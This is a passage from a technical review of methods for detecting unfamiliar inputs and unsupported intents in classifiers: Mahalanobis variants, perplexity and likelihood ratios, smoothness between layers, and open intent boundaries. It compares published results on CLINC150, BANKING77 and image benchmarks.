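The correction raises the AUROC by 16.5 points on CLINC150 (text) and 12.7 on CIFAR-100 (images) when the network has only been pre-trained, but lowers it slightly after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help distinguish the classes, leaving little for the subtraction to cancel. They don't report the variation between runs, so the 0.3-point drop on CLINC150 may be due to chance.

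Intent classifiers are usually fine-tuned, so most developers would gain little from the correction. It matters more to those who use a pre-trained encoder without fine-tuning it, perhaps because a provider offers only the embeddings. But fine-tuning helps more than the correction does. On CLINC150, plain distance with fine-tuning scores six points higher than the relative score without it.

The CLINC150 result is puzzling because Podolskiy and colleagues found that out-of-scope requests stood out in the directions after the 150th, which are roughly the ones the relative score cancels. If all the useful information were in those directions, the AUROC should have fallen sharply. Fine-tuned BERT evidently also separates many of these requests along the directions that distinguish the intents. Podolskiy and colleagues used RoBERTa, so the two models may also differ.

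The text and image tests differ more clearly when the background distance is used alone. Ren and colleagues report that it reaches an AUROC of only 52.9% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so the unfamiliar photos lie well inside the region of the familiar ones. On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues' single-centre score did about as well as the full score, which suggests that most of the out-of-scope requests lie outside the in-scope region, as images do in far benchmarks. Ren and colleagues nevertheless count CLINC150 as a near benchmark.

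The genomes are an exception, because the correction still adds 16 points after fine-tuning. For the genome network trained from scratch, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, although accuracy on familiar test fragments rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

Overfitting is a likely cause, since this network classified 99.96% of its training fragments correctly by the end. For the fine-tuned model, plain distance peaked early at 77.5%, above the relative score's final 72.0%. A developer without unfamiliar fragments to test on couldn't know when to stop training, so the relative score is the safer choice, although it performs only as well as softmax confidence.

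### Image results from 2025 and 2026

Larger image studies support the pattern but not every part of the explanation. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many networks, treating ImageNet's 1,000 classes as familiar. The relative score helped most with networks pre-trained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. On 12 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the plain and relative scores both accepted 37.2% of unfamiliar images on average, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

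Janiak and colleagues also repeated the analysis by direction and found that networks differed greatly in how many directions they needed for good detection. One vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance directions, which Ren and colleagues had found unhelpful, so a developer can't assume that the useful directions are always those with the most variance.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced a different fault in the plain score to the lengths of the embeddings. In many networks, these lengths vary much more than they would if each class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and short embeddings get small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image is familiar. In one network, halving the length of every unfamiliar image's embedding made the detector accept all of those images, and doubling the lengths made it reject them all.

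Their remedy is to divide each embedding by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distances, so that only its direction matters. They tested this on 44 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and two near and three far datasets as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The far figures are calculated from their averages over the near datasets and over all five.

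| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.6% | 44% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 52.9% | 23% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 53.3% | 29% |

Without normalisation, the relative score is better than the plain score on near images and slightly worse on far ones. This is expected from the formula, because a far image is usually far from the training data as a whole, and the subtraction removes part of that distance. After normalisation, the relative score loses its advantage on near images and is clearly worse on far ones. Normalising the plain score is therefore the better default for images.

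Near images remain much harder to detect than far ones. Even with the best score in the table, the average network accepts more than half of the near images. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and one of the strongest networks, accepts 28.7% of near images and 10.3% of far ones with the normalised plain score.

*ReMaD* (2026) also uses fewer directions, applying a rank-reduced Mahalanobis score to embeddings from three versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. Its averages over near and far tests beat both baselines in 22 of 24 cases, but some gains over plain Mahalanobis distance are small. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.736 in one near test and from 0.929 to 0.932 in another.

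Normalisation may help less with intents. Podolskiy and colleagues found that the centres of CLINC150's intents in fine-tuned RoBERTa were almost equally far from the origin, so its feature vectors probably vary less in length than those of the image networks that benefited most. Normalisation did not help three of the 44 networks in Müller and Hein's study, and two of those three belonged to a family whose feature vectors already had nearly uniform lengths.

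### How near tests differ between images and text

Researchers usually make a near test for images by taking the unfamiliar classes from another dataset. CIFAR-10 has cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has leopards and pickup trucks, so each can supply similar but unfamiliar classes for the other. With the network trained from scratch, the relative score reaches 81.0% when CIFAR-100 is the known set and 89.7% when CIFAR-10 is. With a hundred known classes, an unfamiliar photo has more class centres it could fall close to, and CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training photos per class.

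The counterpart in text is a held-out-intent test. In both tests, a researcher can increase the difficulty by choosing more closely related classes, as Zhang and colleagues did with banking intents. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, most of which crowd workers wrote for the purpose, don't form classes, so a researcher can't adjust their difficulty this way.

Closeness also means different things for images and requests. A leopard resembles a cat in its shape, fur and face, but photos of the two still differ in many places. Two requests can differ by a single word, as with sending a text and reading one, while two with the same intent may have no words in common. A network pre-trained on millions of photos has probably learned many features that separate leopards from cats, even if its classifier only needs to recognize cats. For requests, detection may depend on whether the embedding preserves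 a single verb. High scores on near images are therefore weak evidence that the same method will catch near requests.

Image classifiers and assistants also differ in what sets the boundary of the known classes. For images, the dataset's labels set it, so a leopard is outside CIFAR-10 however the classifier is used. For an assistant, the boundary depends on what the service supports. If two banks use the same encoder but only one lets customers freeze a card through the assistant, only the other should reject that request. A general measure of similarity therefore can't determine whether a request is in scope.

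Image tests have labelling errors as well. Müller and Hein note that most of the datasets of unfamiliar images in their benchmark contain some images of ImageNet classes. NINCO, one of the near datasets, has been cleaned of such images. On NINCO, normalisation lowers the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 53.8% to 42.9%, a slightly larger reduction than on the near datasets together.

### The missing test on sibling intents

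There appears to be no published test of relative Mahalanobis distance on held-out sibling intents, the case that matters most for an assistant that supports one of two related actions. Ren and colleagues tested it on CLINC150's ordinary out-of-scope requests. Talur and colleagues held out intents from SNIPS but left the relative score out of their comparison. *Self-Regulated Data-Free Knowledge Amalgamation for Text Classification* (2024) uses the relative score to judge whether a text belongs to a classifier's domain. This is a coarser distinction than whether an assistant supports a particular intent.

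The closest evidence comes from images. In *Learning After Model Deployment*, Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) held out half the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The correction gave only a small gain, although they left the pre-trained network unchanged and the results of Ren and colleagues would suggest a large gain in that case. When images arrived in random order, the average F-score for detecting unfamiliar images was 76.1% with the relative score and 75.3% with the plain one. The figures were 78.7% and 77.8% in their full system, which also used what it had learned about new classes since deployment.

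These F-scores depend on thresholds that Kaymak and colleagues chose by hand, so the gain in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, could be larger. Their network, DINOv2, is newer than those Ren and colleagues used, and its embeddings may contain less irrelevant variation. Either way, relative Mahalanobis distance may not produce a large gain on an unchanged network, even when the unfamiliar classes come from the same dataset.

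For sibling intents, the correction probably has little left to remove after fine-tuning, and it may also cancel any direction in which the siblings differ. An experiment on Zhang and colleagues' banking and credit-card splits could test this by comparing the plain and relative scores on the same near requests before and after fine-tuning. Adding the held-out intents to the training data would then show whether the network can separate them at all.

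## New meaning and new wording: fourteen pairs of text datasets

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts what all the training examples have in common. That only makes sense if a text can be divided into a part that varies with its intent and a part that doesn't. Arora, Huang and He formalize this division and use it to predict which kind of score should respond to each kind of change. They compare a classifier's confidence with the probability a language model assigns to the text.

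### Semantic and background features

Write s for the semantic features of a text x, which help determine its label y, and b for its background features, such as genre or formality. In a film review, "beautifully" would belong to s and "movie" to b. Arora, Huang and He assume that s and b have no features in common, together make up the whole text, and are independent:

p(x) = p(s) p(b).

They also assume that the label depends on the semantic features but not on the background:

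p(s | y) ≠ p(s), p(b | y) = p(b).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to y:

p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) / (p(s) p(b)) = p(s | y) p(y) / p(s).

The background cancels, so the classifier is equally confident about any two texts with the same semantic features. A language model estimates the probability of the text, log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b), where s is the semantic features and b is the background. A change in either part affects this estimate, but the ordinary variation of b can hide a small change in s.

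The derivation also needs s and b to be independent within each class, which doesn't follow from the other assumptions. For example, "sick" is praise in a slangy review and a complaint in a formal one, so style can change what a word indicates about the label even if style and label are unrelated overall.

The division comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), who studied bacterial DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their model's likelihood barely separated known from unknown bacteria, with an AUROC of 62.6. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a background statistic that does little to identify the class. For text, they suggest that very frequent words such as "the" serve as the background.

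### From likelihood to perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text. Each added token lowers the likelihood, so raw likelihood favours short texts. When Arora, Huang and He used it with long IMDB film reviews as the familiar data, almost all the short reviews from SST-2 scored as more familiar than the IMDB ones.

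Perplexity avoids most of this bias by averaging over the T words of the text:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely words at each step. The detector rejects texts with a high perplexity.

### A simulation with known probabilities

Arora, Huang and He first tested the argument on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities and didn't need a model to estimate them. Each example had 200 features with normally distributed values. To simulate new classes, they made 40 features semantic, with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The other 160 had a mean of 0 in both classes. They then generated unfamiliar classes that shared all, some or none of the 40 semantic features.

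Both scores were at chance when overlap was complete, since nothing had changed, and nearly perfect when there was no overlap. At intermediate levels of overlap, confidence generally did better than likelihood.

The set-up also allows a rough calculation for near-complete overlap. If an unfamiliar class keeps 36 of the 40 semantic features and replaces the other four with former background features, the AUROC is about 67 for confidence and 61 for likelihood. If it keeps only 20, the figures are about 99 and 90. Confidence falls in both cases because familiar features are missing. The new features don't affect it, because the classifier gives background features a weight of zero.

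Arora, Huang and He simulated a background shift by moving the means of the background features. Larger shifts were easier to detect using likelihood, but no easier using confidence.

### Results on real text

For the real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify text and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate perplexity. The two have 110 and 117 million parameters, so neither had an advantage in size. Only two of the 14 pairs test new classes. The table gives AUROC.

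| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar classes | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest categories of HuffPost news | The other 36 | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia articles (DBPedia) | Ten others | 75.4 | 88.8 |

Confidence does better than perplexity on both, as the derivation predicts. But on DBPedia, when both detectors have to catch 95% of the unfamiliar articles, perplexity wrongly flags fewer of the familiar ones, though still 78.3% of them.

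In the other 12 pairs, the task stays the same but the source of the texts changes. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain positive and negative reviews. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the first implies the second. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy, in points, from the familiar source to the unfamiliar one. The rows run from the largest fall to the largest rise.

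| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
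| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |

Perplexity performs best on every pair except MNLI against RTE. MNLI covers ten genres, from fiction to telephone calls, so a language model trained on it probably assigns high perplexity to few styles.

A simple word-count classifier, trained on examples from both sources, easily detected these changes of source, with an AUROC of at least 96.7 on all 12 pairs. On the news categories, the same kind of classifier reached only 72.0, lower than RoBERTa's confidence scored without any unfamiliar examples in training. Vocabulary alone doesn't separate the news categories well, which makes the news test more like the problem an assistant faces.

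Perplexity can also fail when the source changes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, used tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Perplexity had an AUROC of 84.4 when the comments were the familiar data, but only 34.6, well below chance, when the tweets were. This is probably because perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and tidy prose can be more predictable than tweets even for a model fine-tuned on tweets.

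### When poor detection is no fault

The last column of the table helps explain why confidence does badly on these pairs. Its AUROC was between 75.6 and 85.9 in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and between 45.1 and 67.1 in the other seven. Confidence seems to reflect how well the classifier performs on the new texts rather than how new they are.

A classifier trained on SST-2 correctly labels 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp's business reviews. This accuracy gives no reason to expect lower confidence on the Yelp reviews, and a developer has little reason to reject them. Arora, Huang and He suggest that adapting the model to the new domain may be better in such cases than detecting the change. For a bank's assistant, "yo whats left in my savings acct" is this kind of input. A benchmark for background shift would count flagging it as correct, even though doing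 so would annoy a customer.

But background shift is sometimes harmful. The classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE, and detection based on confidence still missed many of those texts. In a medical system, where a wrong answer is worse than a refusal, rejecting unfamiliar wording may be justified even if it causes needless fallbacks.

### Challenge datasets

Arora, Huang and He also tested both scores on eight datasets that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers, and both did badly on most of them.

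Perplexity had an AUROC of 98.3 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from templates, but between 42 and 45 on three sets with small changes, such as one misspelled word or the added phrase "and true is true". When that phrase appeared five times in a row, the AUROC fell to 19.6, because repetition makes a text more predictable. The lowest AUROC, 4.5, was on pairs where the second sentence repeated the first but replaced one word with its opposite. Reversing the scores would make the detector excellent on those pairs, but a developer can't know in advance that this will be necessary.

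Confidence worked best on pairs that required reasoning about numbers, with an AUROC of 75.8. On the other seven sets, its AUROC was between 51.6 and 63.7. Challenge data often contain a feature that predicted the label in training but no longer does, so the classifier gives wrong answers with high confidence.

In one of the eight sets, which comes close to the problem of near requests, people edited IMDB reviews as little as possible to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Perplexity reached 53.5 and confidence 63.7. The edited reviews still have a supported label, unlike a request to freeze a card, but the results show how little either score changes when a few words change the meaning of a text.

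### A near request and the two scores

"Freeze my card until Monday" has the same background as the supported requests, because the same customers type it into the same chat window in the same style. Only the few words that carry the new intent can therefore raise its perplexity. In an invented example, a language model fine-tuned on the supported requests might give ordinary words a probability of 0.2 and unusual ones 0.01.

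| Request | Supported? | Unusual words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please show my balance now" | Yes | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| "Send Ottoline ten pounds today" | Yes | 1 of 5 | 9.1 |
| "Freeze my card until Monday" | No | 1 of 5 | 9.1 |
| "yo whats left in my savings acct" | Yes | 3 of 7 | 18.1 |

Any threshold that catches the freeze request also rejects the transfer to someone with a rare name and the slangy balance request. In a text of 230 words, one unusual word would raise perplexity only from 5.0 to about 5.1. In a request of five words, it raises perplexity visibly, even when the request is a supported one.

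Confidence has a different problem, which is that the freeze request has most of the semantic features of a lost-card report, as in the calculation with 36 of 40 features shared. A real classifier may do worse than that calculation suggests if it relies mainly on the word "card", as in the earlier softmax example.

The word "freeze" may not count as semantic under the formal definition, which depends on the labels. Until the developers add a freeze intent, perhaps no label depends on the difference between "freeze" and "cancel". In that case the difference belongs to the background, and the ideal classifier ignores it. The request has a new meaning in the everyday sense, but under the equations only the language model can detect it, and that model also reacts to everything else in the background.

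Arora, Huang and He give a similar example of semantic shift, in which a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers, but their experiments don't include intent data. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested intents using CLINC150, where GPT-2's perplexity had an AUROC of 50.5, compared with 95.7 for RoBERTa's softmax confidence. With 95% of in-scope requests accepted, perplexity missed 97% of out-of-scope requests and softmax confidence missed 19%. The argument predicts that perplexity would fail here, because CLINC150's in-scope and out-of-scope requests share a style. Softmax confidence may have succeeded mostly on out-of-scope requests that are far from the supported ones.

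On ROSTD, perplexity had a higher AUROC than softmax (85.1 against 75.4), but at the threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope requests, it missed 87% of out-of-scope requests, while softmax missed 51%. ROSTD's out-of-scope requests are mostly far ones, so they probably contain many words that are rare in its training data, which can let a language model detect a far request even when its style is familiar.

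### One word with two jobs

Arora, Huang and He acknowledge that separating semantic from background features is a simplification. The separation is easier to defend for a film review, where a reader can point to the words that express a verdict and the words that describe the plot. Requests in CLINC150 average eight or nine tokens, and a single word can be both a semantic and a background feature. In "how skint am I", "skint" shows that the customer wants a balance and also makes the request informal.

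The background may also depend on the intent. Customers who have lost a card probably write with more urgency than those checking a balance, so exclamation marks and "help" become evidence for the lost-card intent. A classifier that learns this could assign other urgent requests to that intent, including unsupported ones. Style would then make the classifier more confident, although it should have no effect according to the derivation.

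The difference between the two kinds of shift still matters in practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis distances from RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. They rescaled each distance by its mean and standard deviation on in-scope validation data, then took the average. On four tests with the same labels but a different source, the average share of unfamiliar texts missed fell from 81% with the fine-tuned distance to 37% with the combined one. On CLINC150, the share missed rose from 12.3% to 14.9%. A developer who expects familiar customers to make new requests would do better with the fine-tuned distance alone, without the added sensitivity to wording.

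### Smoothness between layers

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, looked for a signal in the way a transformer processes a text. The network turns the embedding h_l at layer l into the embedding h_{l+1} at the next layer. Their score measures how much small changes in the first would alter the second:

Σ_i Σ_j (∂h_{l+1,i} / ∂h_{l,j})².

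They expected low values for familiar texts, because fine-tuning should make the steps between layers smoother near the training examples. Computing every derivative would be slow, so they estimate the sum of the squared derivatives. If J is the matrix of derivatives and v and w are random vectors whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of (wᵀJv)² equals this sum. They average over 50 pairs of vectors. The method needs the network's weights but no training data, so developers can use it on a downloaded classifier that someone else fine-tuned.

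The table gives AUROC for the score at the last step between layers. In the new-class test, the even-numbered groups of 20 Newsgroups are familiar and the odd-numbered groups are unfamiliar. In the new-domain test, SST-2 is familiar and Yelp is unfamiliar.

| Network | Test | Smoothness | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | New classes | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| RoBERTa | New domain | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| ELECTRA | New classes | 62.5 | 63.2 |
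| ELECTRA | New domain | 59.4 | 43.0 |

The smoothness score did best of the methods they tried on the new domain, but 62.7 is a weak result. In Arora, Huang and He's experiment, GPT-2's perplexity reached 98.7 on the same pair of datasets, though this method needs a second model fine-tuned on the training texts. Softmax did so badly partly because Yelp's reviews are longer and contain more clues, which makes the classifiers more accurate and more confident on them than on SST-2.

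Jelenić and colleagues suggest that their score is sensitive to how the network encodes a text, while scores based on the output are better at detecting an unknown class. The test of new classes is also quite hard. If the groups are numbered alphabetically, as is usual, PC hardware and Mac hardware discussions fall on opposite sides of the split. No method, including Mahalanobis distance, scored above 72.0 on this test. A freeze request would probably look smooth too, because it lies among the lost-card examples, where training has smoothed the steps.

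### Likelihood ratios with larger models

If the background hides a change of meaning, one remedy is to remove the background's effect on the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues train a second model on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations destroy most of the meaning but leave the background statistics intact. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p is the original model and p₀ is the second. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the semantic part remains.

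Gangal and colleagues applied this method to requests by replacing about half of the words with random ones. On held-out intents from SNIPS, the ratio raised AUROC from 81.7 to 94.0, while softmax confidence reached 93.5. All three figures varied by several points between splits, so the ratio matched softmax confidence without clearly beating it, but it needed no intent labels.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a large language model before fine-tuning as the background model, so a developer who has fine-tuned such a model already has both models needed for the ratio. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, AUROC on CLINC150 was 82.1 for raw likelihood and 91.7 for the ratio. Mahalanobis distance with intent labels reached 98.2, and the researchers think CLINC150's 150 labels give that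 method a lot of extra information. The 13-billion-parameter version did no better, with 82.0 for raw likelihood and 91.5 for the ratio.

They also found that short questions contain little for the ratio to measure. One remedy was to have the fine-tuned model answer the question and then score the answer. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics answered a question about nuclear power plants in the US with pointless arithmetic. Scoring the answer given the question raised AUROC from 21 to 74 against one set of general questions. This would probably help less with the freeze request, because a model fine-tuned on a bank's conversations would give a fluent answer about lost cards.

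Shaheen and Mendelson repeated the contrast in 2026 with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The ratio had an AUROC above 99 when both the source and the subject changed, for example from forum posts to film reviews, but between 73 and 82 when they held out categories from a single collection of news articles. The larger version was no better overall on the news categories or on CLINC150. *SCOPE* (2026), a newer test inside a language model, likewise finds that distance scores change greatly when a request is paraphrased without changing its intent, while new banking intents remain hard to reject.

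Some of the errors on news come from the labels. Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as the familiar category and examined the science and technology articles that their own detector rated as most familiar. Many were about the profits and losses of technology companies, such as a report that Intel had posted higher earnings. A reader who didn't know the label could reasonably file that article under business.

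## Training a boundary around each supported intent

Most of the scores described so far are computed from the output or embeddings of a classifier trained only to tell supported intents apart. Open intent classification changes the training so that the system learns either a closed region around each known intent or an extra class for everything else. The system then gives each request one of K + 1 labels, which are the K known intents and "open", meaning unknown. The developer has no unknown requests to train on or to tune a threshold with. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* that this rule is stricter than in open set recognition, the related problem in computer vision, where researchers may tune their settings on unknown classes.

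### The 25/50/75% test

Researchers usually run held-out-intent tests with 25%, 50% and 75% of a dataset's intents known. They choose the known intents at random and pool the rest into a single unknown class. They repeat the draw, often ten times, and report the average F1 on the unknown class and on the known intents, weighting each known intent equally. The standard datasets are CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow, a collection of 20,000 titles of programming questions on 20 topics. Researchers usually add CLINC150's own 1,200 out-of-scope requests to the unknown class, and these make up just over half of that class when 75% of the intents are known.

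Choosing the known intents at random mixes easy cases with hard ones. CLINC150 has one intent for freezing an account and another for asking why an account is blocked. If 25% or 75% of the intents are known, a random draw makes one of these two known and the other unknown only 38% of the time. In the other draws, the system supports both or neither, and the test doesn't contain this hard case. An unknown intent's most similar intent is known about a quarter of the time when 25% of intents are known, and about three quarters of the time when 75% are. The published F1 averages over all these cases, and none of the papers discussed here appears to score near and far requests separately.

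The choice of known intents affects the results. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran ten methods, each on five draws of known intents. For one widely used method on BANKING77, the standard deviation of overall F1 was about 3 points when 25% of the intents were known and 0.6 when 75% were. Part of this spread comes from randomness in training, which also varied between runs.

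### A radius for each intent

That method is the adaptive decision boundary, which Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) proposed in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*. It puts a sphere around each known intent:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the known intents with the ordinary softmax loss.
2. Compute an embedding z for every training example, and average the embeddings of each intent k to get its centre c_k.
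3. Give each intent a radius Δ_k and adjust it by gradient descent, leaving the embeddings unchanged.
4. Reject a new request if it lies outside every sphere. Otherwise, assign it to the intent with the closest centre.

The loss for the third step is

L = (1/N) Σ_i [δ_i (‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖ − Δ_{y_i}) + (1 − δ_i)(Δ_{y_i} − ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖)],

where y_i is the intent of example i, and δ_i is 1 if the example lies outside its intent's sphere and 0 if it lies inside. Examples outside push the radius out, because the system would reject those supported requests. Examples inside pull it in, because a larger sphere leaves more room for unknown requests.

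In both cases, the term in brackets is the gap between the example's distance and the radius, so the loss is the average size of that gap. Suppose five lost-card examples lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from their centre. A radius of 3 gives a loss of 2.2, and a radius of 2 or 4 gives 2.4. The example at 10 affects the radius no more than the one at 4 does, so a single oddly worded or mislabelled request can't inflate the sphere.

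The radius stops changing when as many examples lie outside it as inside, which happens at the median distance from the centre. A radius of that size would make the assistant reject about half of the requests it supports, and the known F1 could not exceed 67%. Yet Zhang, Xu and Lin report a known F1 of up to 89% and describe the learned spheres as containing most known examples. The distances must therefore be longer while the radius is being learned than at test time. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and scatters the embeddings.

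Covering only half of each intent's training examples would be a poor target. Zou and colleagues tested spheres that cover a fixed share of them on CLINC150. With 25% of the intents known, overall F1 was 72.3% when the spheres covered 80% of the examples, 83.2% when they covered 97.5%, and 80.1% when they covered all of them. With 75% known, covering all of them was best, at 89.3%. The spheres covering all the examples did slightly better than the learned radius in the same paper, which scored 79.2% with 25% known and 88.8% with 75% known. But these untrained spheres used embeddings from contrastive training, which gathers each intent's examples more tightly, so the embeddings may matter more than how the radius is chosen.

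Later methods change how the boundary is learned or what shape it takes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*, object that the radius depends only on the intent's own examples, so it can't shrink when unknown requests fall inside the sphere. Their loss also uses examples of other known intents, shrinking the sphere if these are close and expanding it if they are far away. Zou and colleagues replace the sphere with an ellipsoid, which can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Xu and colleagues split each intent into two clusters and draw a boundary around each, since customers may express the same intent in different ways.

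### An extra class with artificial examples

*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an extra class for out-of-scope requests, as in the CLINC150 baselines. It trains that class on two kinds of manufactured substitutes instead of real out-of-scope requests.

The first kind is a mixture of two known requests. The method takes the embeddings h_α and h_β of two training examples with different intents, draws a number θ between 0 and 1, and computes

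h = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α.

The method labels the resulting point, which lies on the line between the two examples, as out of scope. The point corresponds to no actual sentence, but the classifier doesn't need one because its input is an embedding. The second kind of out-of-scope example is a real sentence from an unrelated source, such as a question about a Wikipedia article or a review of a film or business. Each training batch contains roughly one unrelated sentence and four mixtures for every known request. BERT and a small classifier with K + 1 outputs learn from all three together, and the finished system needs no threshold.

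Training with mixtures helps much more than training with unrelated sentences. On CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known, unknown F1 was 87.8% with mixtures alone, 36.9% with unrelated sentences alone and 92.4% with both. The source of the unrelated sentences made little difference. On BANKING77 with 75% of the intents known, however, accuracy dropped clearly when a batch with 100 known requests contained 5,000 mixtures instead of the usual 400. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall inside known intents and teach the classifier to reject supported requests.

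### Two frozen encoders

DROID, which Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) present in *DROID*, keeps the extra class and its artificial examples but changes the embeddings. It extends a system called DETER, from Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. DROID works as follows:

1. Embed each request with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose model, and with a second encoder called TSDAE. The second encoder has learned from unlabelled requests by reconstructing sentences from damaged copies.
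2. Leave both encoders unchanged, and pass each embedding through its own small network, which reduces it to 256 numbers.
3. Join the two results and train a classifier with K + 1 outputs on known requests, about 500 mixtures and about 500 unrelated questions.
4. Reject a request if the extra class wins or if the highest probability is below 0.7.

Rashwan and colleagues' system trains only about 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 125 million for Zhan and colleagues' system. Rashwan and colleagues say they chose the threshold using only in-scope validation data, but they also list 221 unrelated sentences in the validation set. Those sentences must have influenced the choice, because no threshold can beat zero on supported requests alone. Raising it would only reject more requests that should be accepted.

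How well DROID's second encoder works depends heavily on the text it was adapted to. In DETER's tests on BANKING77 with 25% of the intents known, the F1 score on known intents was 87.5% after adaptation to CLINC150's requests, 65.6% without adaptation and 62.4% after adaptation to technical questions about Ubuntu.

### Results with 75% of intents known

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for known and unknown intents. The first four rows come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran every method with the same BERT model and the same ten draws. Softmax confidence uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. DA-ADB is their version of the adaptive boundary. It also trains the embeddings to lie clearly closer to one centre than to the next.

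| Method | CLINC150 known | CLINC150 unknown | BANKING77 known | BANKING77 unknown | StackOverflow known | StackOverflow unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.7 | 63.9 | 85.0 | 46.1 | 81.4 | 37.9 |
| Extra class | 86.7 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 59.9 | 81.2 | 45.2 |
| Adaptive boundary | 89.0 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 74.1 |
| DA-ADB | 88.4 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 74.6 |
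| DROID | 93.2 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 90.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 66.3 | 87.1 | 70.3 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 |

On BANKING77, the first four methods score within two points of each other on known intents, but their scores on unknown intents span 23 points. A boundary around each intent therefore improves rejection with almost no loss in performance on the known ones.

The scores in the extra class's row are probably too low. Zhan and colleagues report an unknown F1 of 86.3% on CLINC150 and 65.4% on StackOverflow at this share. The rerun seems to have left out the unrelated sentences. Its description mentions only mixtures, and its 79.6% on CLINC150 is close to the 80.4% that Zhan and colleagues got from mixtures alone. On BANKING77, the two versions are less than a point apart, which makes sense because all of that dataset's unknown requests are about banking.

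### The gap between CLINC150 and BANKING77

BANKING77 covers a single subject in fine detail, so the gap between scores on CLINC150 and BANKING77 roughly indicates how much harder close requests are to detect. The next table shows how many points higher unknown F1 is on CLINC150 than on BANKING77, using each method's own published results.

| Method | Year | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
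| Adaptive boundary | 2020 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 17.5 |
| Extra class | 2021 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 25.6 |
| DA-ADB | 2022 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 16.6 |
| DROID | 2025 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
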